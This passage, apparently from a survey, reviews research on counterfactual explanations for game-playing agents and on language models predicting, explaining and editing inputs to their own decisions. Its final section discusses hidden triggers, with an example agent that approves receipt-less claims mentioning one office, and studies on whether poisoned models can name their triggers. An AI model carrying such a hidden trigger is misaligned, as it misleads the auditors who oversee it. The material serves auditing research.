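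For the 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues gave participants a task with a right answer. They trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, but hid one agent's ship from it by masking that part of the screen. Sixty non-experts played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent had a malfunction and which of four kinds of object it could not see. They then looked at 20 explanations, ten per agent, each showing the original screen, a changed screen and the differences highlighted. For each explanation, they ticked the objects the agent seemed to attend to. After seeing a chart of their ticks, they answered the same two questions again.

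Half of the participants saw generated states. The other half saw real frames, which a program picked from 25 million recorded ones by finding the nearest frame where the agent had acted differently.

| Changed screens shown | Picked the flawed agent after the videos | Picked it after the explanations | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

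Nobody had correctly named the flaw from the videos alone, though guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Generated states helped a great deal. Real frames didn't help and may have done harm, but the drop from 63 to 47 percent could be due to chance. Even 25 million frames often contained no close match, so the nearest frame might have many more aliens or show a game that had just restarted. In some of these frames, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

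This is good evidence that non-experts can use counterfactual states, but the task suited the method. The generated states for the flawed agent never moved the ship, so participants only had to notice which object stayed still. They also knew that one of the two agents was flawed, and they chose its flaw from four options. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see, which an auditor couldn't do without knowing which agent was flawed.

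### Translating a screen from one action to another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treated the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the field alone. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and save each frame with the action the agent chose. To reach more varied situations, replace a fifth of the actions with random ones, but leave those frames out of the data.
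2. Sort the frames into groups by action. Remove duplicates and trim the larger groups, so that common actions don't dominate.
3. Train a generator that takes a frame and a wanted action and draws a new frame. Alongside it, train a second network, the discriminator, to judge whether a frame is real and which action group it belongs to.

Training rewards the generator for producing realistic frames that the discriminator puts in the target group. The generator must also be able to translate each new frame back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only frames and actions, so it works without access to the agent's network, and it generates a counterfactual state in about a hundredth of a second.

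Huber and colleagues then fed the generated frames back into the agents. The action changed as intended in 46 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 percent for the earlier method. They think the earlier method did badly partly because its training never required the finished frame to produce the intended action. Their own generator has a milder form of this weakness because it is trained against a discriminator that only approximates the agent's choices. Where that approximation is wrong, an edit can produce the intended output from the discriminator without changing the real agent's action.

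Some failures may also come from the test. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues copied it four times, which removes all motion from the scene.

A picture on which the agent doesn't pick *a′* is a wrong answer to the question. If the agent always acts the same way in the same state, a tool can detect this by running the policy once and discard the picture before anyone sees it. For the agents above, that would leave between 30 and 54 percent of requests unanswered on the first attempt.

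Huber and colleagues also gave people a harder task than spotting a blind agent. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one for the normal game score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five typical screens per agent and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw no counterfactual states averaged 0.8 out of three points, compared with 1.18 for those who saw states from Olson's method and 1.65 for those who saw states from the new method.

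The new method's gain over no explanation was statistically significant, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactual states, could apply only to groups that had them.

Better understanding didn't help participants choose which agent should score points or survive on their behalf; the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. The agent trained to stay alive lasted about nine times as long as the one trained on the normal score but earned less than half as many points, though people often assume that a player who survives longer will score more. Participants who saw counterfactual states were no more satisfied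 than those who saw none, and some complained about visual errors.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used a different kind of generator. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers trained a second model on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the state before an action. Given the action a user wanted, this model generates an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand. In a test, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game and had to work out which object someone had tampered with and how. Those who saw the generated images understood the agent significantly better. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent on fixed layouts, so every failure came from a change to a familiar scene.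 A policy that works in many layouts would probably be harder to explain this way.

### Causes that an edited state can miss

All these generators change what the agent observes. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that an action may also depend on the agent's current goal, how it weighs competing objectives, unexpected events, and social or legal expectations. In one of their examples, a self-driving taxi takes a passenger on a detour. The useful explanation is that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. A generator that changes only the traffic around the car might never produce this explanation.

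The problem is more serious when the cause is not among the agent's inputs. A program can edit a goal that the agent receives as an input, and a blocked road will normally appear in a driving agent's camera image. Objectives can be harder to change. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a car that fails to slow down and hits the vehicle ahead, and the explanation is that it would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed. If the car's preference for speed came from the rewards used in training, it is built into the policy's weights, and no change to the scene will show what a more cautious car would have done. Showing that requires a change to the policy itself. COUNTERPOL, a method described in *BXRL* (2026), searches for such a change.

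Gajcin and Dusparic also question whether a single action is the right thing to explain. A passenger is unlikely to ask why the steering wheel turned by two degrees but may well ask why the car chose this route. The reverse question becomes "When would you have followed a different plan?" Checking an answer requires running the agent for many steps.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles and insulin doses, raise another difficulty. If an agent that controls an insulin pump gives 0.030 units, a state in which it would give 0.031 technically changes its action but explains nothing. The questioner needs to set a threshold by asking, for example, "When would you give more than 0.05 units?"

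In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) took recorded sequences of actions from insulin dosing and a simulated moon landing, and searched for similar sequences that would have earned more reward. In one case, slightly different insulin doses over an hour raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. This tells a doctor which doses the agent should have given, but not what situation would have led the agent to give them. Work of this kind is fairly common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six methods that compare an agent's actions with an alternative sequence.

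### States the agent could reach

A counterfactual state can look realistic even if the agent could never reach it. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a program looked for a position in which a particular move would be best. It found one very similar to the current position, but no sequence of legal moves leads there. Captured pieces don't return and pawns don't move backwards, so two positions can differ by one piece and still be unreachable from each other.

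Someone who wants the agent to act differently needs a state they can bring about, but an engineer who wants to know what the policy responds to may also learn something from an impossible state. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include such states. However, the agent may never have encountered anything like them in training, so its behaviour in them may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

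Gajcin and Dusparic's method, RACCER, starts from a real state and tries sequences of actions in the environment, searching for a reachable state where the agent would choose differently. It ranks sequences higher if they are short, if the agent would be likely to follow them, and if they reliably lead to the same state even when the environment is partly random. One version searches forward from the present to find what could still change the decision. Another goes back several steps and tries different actions from there, which suits the question "Why didn't you ...?"

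*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which the researchers had adapted to lists of numbers. The agent moved bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme, using 38 facts such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers asked for explanations of 100 decisions.

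| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Share of facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER, changing the future | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER, changing the past | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training first. A state counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. Almost a fifth of GANterfactual-RL's states broke at least one rule. RACCER's states always followed the rules because they came from running the simulation. But RACCER needs a simulation that can restart from any chosen state, and restoring a state faithfully poses the same problems as in any other rerun.

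All four methods found a situation that changed the agent's action for 99 percent of the decisions, but the test was lenient because any different action counted, even sending six bikes instead of five. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone, and there is reason to doubt it, because even the version that changed the fewest facts altered about 12 of the 38. To find out which of those 12 mattered, an engineer would have to undo them one at a time, then in combination, rerunning the policy each time.

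## Asking a language model what it would do

A language model can describe in words what it would do in a hypothetical situation, without using a simulator or a search. These predictions would be most useful for long tasks that are hard to rerun, but researchers mostly test them on short prompts, where they can check every prediction against the model's actual behavior.

### Posing a question that can be scored

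Binder and colleagues score self-predictions as follows:

1. Choose a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and a property of the answer that a program can check, such as its second letter.
2. Send the prompt to the model in a new conversation and record the property of its answer.
3. In a separate conversation, quote the prompt and ask the model what the second letter of its answer would be.
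4. Repeat this for many prompts. Compare the share of correct predictions with the share a guesser would get by always naming the commonest second letter.

The question is about a property of the answer because a model asked "What would you answer?" can simply answer the prompt. A match would then show little more than that the model answers the same way when the prompt is quoted. Two free-form answers can also say the same thing in different words, so someone would have to judge whether they match. Binder and colleagues also asked about less trivial properties than a letter, such as whether the model's output would favour a short-term or a long-term option.

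The two conversations have to be separate because a model can see everything earlier in its own conversation. If the expense agent has just escalated a claim, it can say what it would do by looking back at what it did. If it has just predicted that it would escalate, it may escalate to stay consistent.

The comparison in step 4 stops an agent from getting credit for predicting what nearly always happens. Suppose the expense desk approves 80 percent of claims. An agent that always predicts "approve" is right 80 percent of the time without distinguishing between claims, so a score of 82 percent would be unimpressive. Prompts that every model answers alike are poor tests for a similar reason. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore used open-ended requests and checked that different models answered them differently.

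Researchers also have to decide whether the model may write anything before it predicts. If it may, it can draft its whole answer and copy the second letter from the draft, which amounts to a rerun. Naphade and colleagues forbade any writing before the prediction because they wanted to know what a model can predict without first producing the answer. An engineer who only wants a correct prediction has no reason to forbid it.

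### Earlier tests

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, called this ability hypothetical consistency. They showed OpenAI models the opening of a Wikipedia passage or a dialogue and asked each model to pick its own continuation from five options of one to six words. Of the other four options, three came from other models and one came from the original text.

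Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26 to 31 percent on Wikipedia and 30 to 37 percent on dialogue. GPT-4 reached 59.9 percent on dialogue when the continuations were six words long, but only 17.9 to 27.4 percent on Wikipedia. The 59.9 percent score is hard to interpret because the other options came from much weaker models or from the original text, so GPT-4 could have done well by choosing the continuation that read most like a modern chatbot.

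The Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, includes more direct tests of self-prediction. According to Lindsey's summary, several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. In another test, models had to say which of two decision rules they would follow in a situation that both rules fitted equally well. Every model scored only slightly above chance.

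### Training a model to predict itself

Predicting its own output is an unusual task for a language model, so a low score may only mean that the model has never practised it. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples, each pairing a question about a hypothetical prompt with the correct answer, taken from the model's recorded behaviour. They then tested the models on datasets they had left out of training, so a model could not succeed just by remembering how it had behaved on that kind of prompt.

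Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with this kind of question rather than from self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a comparison between models, called cross-prediction. They trained two models on the same data about the first model's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted that behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better, it seems to be using something the second one lacks.

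Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than a Llama model trained on GPT-4o's data, so the first result doesn't simply reflect Llama being better at this kind of task.

A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the gap. When Binder and colleagues gave the outside model more examples, cross-prediction accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent.

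"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" also tested whether a model's predictions about itself keep up when its behaviour changes. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers trained it further on ordinary answers that changed how it behaved, without any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If the model had only been repeating facts about itself from the first round of training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better. This is useful for anyone supervising a regularly updated agent, although the predictions were still wrong about most of the new behaviour.

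### Predicting a spread of answers

When a model's answers vary between runs, a good prediction of its own answer should reflect how often each one occurs. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second letter is "a" in both "cat" and "bat", so a well-calibrated model asked to predict the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70 percent and "e" 30 percent. If it considered only its most likely answer, "cat", it would give "a" close to 100 percent.

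A model's most likely answer doesn't always have the most likely property. If the model answered "cat" 40 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "hen" 30 percent, the second letter of its most likely answer would be "a", but over many runs the second letter would be "e" 60 percent of the time. The questioner therefore has to specify whether they mean the answer at temperature 0 or the results of repeated runs.

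Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour gave probabilities that matched that behaviour better than the probabilities given by other models trained to predict it. Better-matched probabilities make a model more useful even if it is right only half the time, because people can use them to judge which of its predictions are more likely to be correct.

### Self-simulation and where it fails

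Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. While processing the question, the model computes what it would output, such as "bear", and then the property it was asked about, "e", without writing "bear". Because this uses the same process that produces the real answer, the prediction should change when the behaviour does, as it partly did in the retraining experiment.

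Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs. Each piece of text a model writes depends on the pieces before it. To predict the first word of an answer, a model has to simulate only one step, but to predict how a story will end, it would have to simulate hundreds of steps before writing anything.

A model trained to predict its own behavior had no advantage in predicting whether it would give up an answer after a user pushed back. It scored 74.5 percent, while a different model trained to predict its behavior scored 76.5 percent. Self-simulation may be harder here because the model would have to simulate its first answer and its reply to the objection, then compare the two. Models may also yield to pushback in such similar ways that a different model can predict the behavior about as well.

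Models have also shown no advantage in answering other questions about themselves that matter to an auditor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, in a test with two models of about 8 billion parameters, cross-trained models predicted the effects of prompt edits as well as self-trained ones. Blandfort and Pawar found that, without training, models' predictions about themselves barely correlated with their behaviour across nine behavioural tests (0.04), and that asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well.

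### What an advantage over other models means

A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, argued that a model's advantage in predicting itself is unsurprising because putting a prompt inside a hypothetical question is close to rephrasing it, so the same processes produce both answers. The reader compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting a linear regression and another kind of statistical model to each half. The two linear regressions may well agree with each other more than with the other models, but nobody would call them introspective for that reason.

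*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether models have an advantage in reporting on themselves that similarity between models can't explain. It compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities that the same models, and others, assign to text. A model's answers agreed more with the probabilities of models that resembled it, but they agreed with its own probabilities no more than this resemblance would predict.

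Lindsey suggests a reading that accommodates both sides: a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, which makes it better at modelling itself than at modelling others, but this doesn't show that it is aware of how it processes anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reach a similar conclusion about self-simulation. They require that an introspective report come from a second-order representation, which is a representation of another internal state. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them, and they argue that simulating an answer need not involve anything more.

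The objection that a hypothetical question merely rephrases the real one is a good reason not to call the result introspection, but a much weaker reason to think the predictions are useless. If the question makes the model run part of its ordinary decision process, the answer carries information about that process, which is what an engineer wants. A bigger concern for an engineer is that the question may not trigger the same process, because the real task is long or involves tools, or because the description omits something the agent would notice.

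### Newer models without special training

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models without fine-tuning. In one task, each model had to predict a particular word near the start of its own answer. Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 60.4 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57.0 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models, scored 42.6 percent, so newer models were not reliably better.

On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' comparison because the other models had no training data about the model they were predicting. They may have lacked information about its habits, such as opening with a compliment. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models have privileged access.

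A second experiment tested how well a model can predict the decisions it reaches after long reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three judging models disagreed most. They let a model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. In separate conversations without reasoning, they asked the same model either to give its immediate probabilities or to predict what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were.

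This is surprising if self-simulation is the only route to a correct prediction, since nothing short of the full reasoning should reveal where it ends. The measure of closeness may explain part of the result. Naphade and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two options is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the reasoned probability of the first option and *q* is the predicted one. Lower is better, and confident errors cost a lot. If the reasoned probability is 50 percent, an immediate answer of 95 percent scores 0.83 and a prediction of 70 percent scores 0.09. Being asked to predict a careful future decision could make a model hedge more, which would improve its score on hard dilemmas even if it knew nothing about where its reasoning would lead. Comparing the predictions with a simple rule that pulls every immediate answer towards 50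 percent would help to separate these explanations.

Naphade and colleagues also investigated whether self-prediction originates in ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although its training had included no such questions. The simplest explanation, which is close to the LessWrong reader's, is that the model had learned to produce a certain label in response to a certain question, and still did so when the question appeared inside a hypothetical.

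### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting one output at a time tells an engineer little about why the agent chooses as it does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models the more general question of how heavily they weigh each attribute when choosing between options.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Each kind of option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100. The score of an option is the sum

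*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the option's value on an attribute, rescaled to a common range, and each *w* is the weight. The character picks the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, each with values from 0 to 1, and his weights are +80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. Condo A has values of 0.9 and 0.8, so it scores 72 − 24 = 48. Condo B has values of 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 3 = 37, and Macbeth picks A. The reverse question can be answered from the same weights. With everything else unchanged, Macbeth would pick B if condo A's ceiling value fell below about 0.76. Someone who knew the weights could answer every forward and reverse question about Macbeth's condo choices without asking the model again.

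Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the choice but not the weights. The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the decision and to report only its weights.

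In a second round of fine-tuning, they gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new characters. The models had not learned preferences for these characters, so their choices depended on existing associations about what such a person would like. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

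| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, reports by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, no training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

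The first row rules out common sense as the main source of the reports on learned preferences, since the original models also had common sense but could not guess the weights. The fine-tuned models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices either, because no choices appeared in the conversation. For the new characters, common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports, so these results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

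A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 for about 55 percent. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation in people is about 0.80. At these levels, an auditor can use a report to get a reasonable idea of which attributes matter, but would often predict close decisions incorrectly.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model on Macbeth's choices might also have separately taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. Its reports would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes its choices.

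### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between intended and actual weights, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their new preferences.

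Accurate reports also came much later in training than accurate choices. At one point in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation between actual and intended weights was 0.82, while the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.25. After three times as many training steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model can describe how it does a task just because it does the task well. Of the two Google Gemma-4 models tested, again only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, gave accurate reports, but it learned to do so without the long delay.

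Atkinson and colleagues traced the change to where the model stores the preferences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from successive layers and noted when the choices and reports broke down. In the model with accurate reports, this happened five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the later layers that produce reports to use it.

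They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences in those layers, its reports became much more accurate.

Finally, they asked whether the model's choices and its reports depend on the same parts of the network. They built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of a single new character. One model in each pair started from the early stage of training, when reports were poor, and the other from the late stage. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured the overlap between the two sets of contributions as a cosine similarity, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. The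 average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

This is evidence against the idea that accurate reports come from a wholly separate disposition, although a similarity of 0.34 still allows for large differences. Every accurate model in the comparison had also started from the later stage of training, so the measure might partly reflect how long a model had trained. Testing the measure on accurate and inaccurate models with the same amount of training would show whether an auditor could use it to decide which reports to trust.

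## Asking a language model which inputs would change its behaviour

An engineer can also ask a language model which inputs would change its behaviour. The engineer can give the model a particular case and ask it to edit the input so that its answer would have been different. For game-playing agents, a separate generator makes these edits. The engineer can also ask, without giving a case, which conditions trigger a behaviour, such as approving claims that have no receipt. Neither task needs special software, but the model's answers are often wrong, and some of the errors are hard to detect.

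### Validity and minimality

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, judged the edits that models say would change their answers on two properties. An edit is valid if the model gives the other answer when given the edited input. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the answer. In their example, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made the rating low, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have. If the model still gives a high rating at 110, the reply is false. If the rating would already be low at 130, the reply is true but makes the patient look much further from a low rating than he is.

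Testing validity takes three steps:

1. Ask the model for its answer to the original input.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that it would have given a different answer, which the tester specifies.
3. Send the edited input in a new conversation and check whether the model gives the specified answer.

Minimality is harder to test because the tester has to know the smallest edit that would have worked, and free text allows too many edits to try them all. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three tasks with so few facts that they could ask each model about every possible case. The models used age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (1,920 cases), area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 cases), and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient has heart disease (1,936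 cases).

To measure the size of an edit, they used Gower's distance. For a case *z* with *p* facts and an edited case *z′*, it is

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / (range of fact *k*),

which runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite extremes. Areas in the house task run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so taking 500 square feet off a house is a distance of 500/9,500 divided by four, or about 0.013. Removing one of five bedrooms is a distance of about 0.063. The excess distance of a valid edit is its own distance from the original minus that of the smallest edit that would have worked.

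### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. In another, they asked for the smallest such change, explained Gower's distance, and said that the revised data should fall just across the model's own decision boundary. The table gives averages over the seven models.

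| Task | Request | Edits that worked | Excess distance of working edits | Edits that were exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any edit | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any edit | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

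When the models were free to make any edit, their edits nearly always changed their answer but were much larger than necessary. An excess distance of 0.36 means overshooting by 36 percent of the greatest possible distance between two cases. When o3 had to edit a house so that it would price it above $1.5 million, it set every fact to its maximum (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46 percent of cases. The same edit would work for almost any cheaper house, so it reveals very little about why the model priced this one as it did.

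When the models had to find the smallest edit that would change the answer, most of their edits were too small to change it. The low excess distances in those rows overstate the models' performance, because the average includes only edits that worked, and a small edit works mainly when the case is already close to the boundary.

Both errors could mislead people at the expense desk. Suppose the language model follows the table of eight rows exactly, and an employee asks what would have got the hotel bill approved (row 2, over the limit with a receipt but no note). The model replies, "An amount within the limit and a manager's note." It does approve that combination (row 5), but a note alone would have been enough. The employee can't undo the spending, so they may give up on the claim.

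Another employee, whose claim is over the limit and has neither a receipt nor a note (row 4), asks for the smallest change that would get it approved. The model replies, "A receipt." Adding one gives row 2, which the model escalates, so the employee tracks down a receipt that doesn't get the claim approved.

### Why the models miss their own boundary

The edits don't seem to fail because the models' answers are too unstable to have a clear boundary. Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, and 91.4 percent of the edits that had originally failed did so under every wording. Difficulty comparing distances might hold back the weaker models. When asked to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, the models trained to reason at length were right at least 98 percent of the time, and the others 58 to 72 percent. But o3 made no mistakes on this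 test, and most of its small edits still failed to change its answer.

The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers well. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while editing houses. In them, the model reasoned about what makes houses expensive but never considered how it would answer about the edited house. They then instructed it to follow a six-step plan that involved proposing an edit, predicting its own answer, adjusting the edit and repeating. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the valid edits became slightly less minimal. Many of the predictions in the model's reasoning were wrong.

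A model that could reliably predict its own answers could find a minimal edit by trying out candidates in its reasoning. If a model can't do this, an engineer can run it on the candidates instead. Suppose the model's answer changes only once as a house gets bigger. The engineer can then find the switching point among the 20 possible areas in at most five runs by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. For short inputs like these, the engineer has little reason to rely on the model's own edit.

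All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so their results give no strong reason to expect newer models to improve.

### Editing reviews and arithmetic problems

In a newer experiment, larger models were much better at making edits that reversed their own verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their verdict. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent.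 Across all the tests, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

These prompts also asked for minimal edits, yet the larger models did far better than those in the house-price test. A likely reason is that a single word can change a review a lot. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" can move a short review well past the boundary, whereas taking 500 square feet off a house often isn't enough to cross it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but they did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, so they couldn't tell whether the models changed more than necessary.

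In another version of the test, the model was asked to list the words behind its verdict and then change only those. The edits became smaller in most tests and more often fell on words that human readers had marked as evidence. But they worked about as often as before, 63 percent of the time against 62 percent, averaged over all models and both tasks. Agreement with human readers makes an edit more plausible, but it doesn't make the edit more faithful to how the model reached its verdict. If a model had learned to call any review positive when it mentioned a certain director, the correct edit would be to delete the director's name, which no reader would have marked.

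Overshooting does not help when the edit has to produce one exact answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including school arithmetic problems. For each arithmetic problem, the model had to revise the text so that its own answer would change to a given number, 1 to 10 higher than its original answer. Only 0 to 13 percent of these edits were valid, compared with 42 to 99 percent for one-sentence film reviews.

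In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the total with gummy worms. The answer is 16 pounds, and a Llama model had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked. When the model received its revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26, so it got both the edit and the sum wrong. The models had to answer without writing out their working, so some of the low scores probably reflect weak mental arithmetic more than a lack of self-knowledge.

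The same study shows why the final check needs a new conversation. When the check included the earlier exchange, the validity of Mistral Small's edits to arithmetic problems rose from 0 to 86 percent. The request for an edit contained the target number, so the model could repeat it. But on yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, including the earlier exchange lowered the validity of the larger Llama model's edits from 90 to 77 percent.

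### Why a learned rule can be hard to recall in reverse

An auditor often has no particular case to start from, but worries that the model has a trigger, a condition that sets off a behaviour it doesn't otherwise show. Suppose the expense agent has learned from old records to approve any claim that mentions the Lisbon office, with or without a receipt. The auditor would like to ask, "When do you approve claims that have no receipt?" and be told that the agent approves them when they mention the Lisbon office.

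There is some evidence that models can describe what they have learned. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as a preference for short-sighted decisions, and then asked the models about it. The models could describe the behaviour without being trained to do so, according to the summary in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

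Naming a trigger was much harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even advanced models failed to do it in the work by Betley and colleagues. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reports that later research also found that models' ability to describe a behaviour is severely limited when the behaviour appears only under a narrow trigger.

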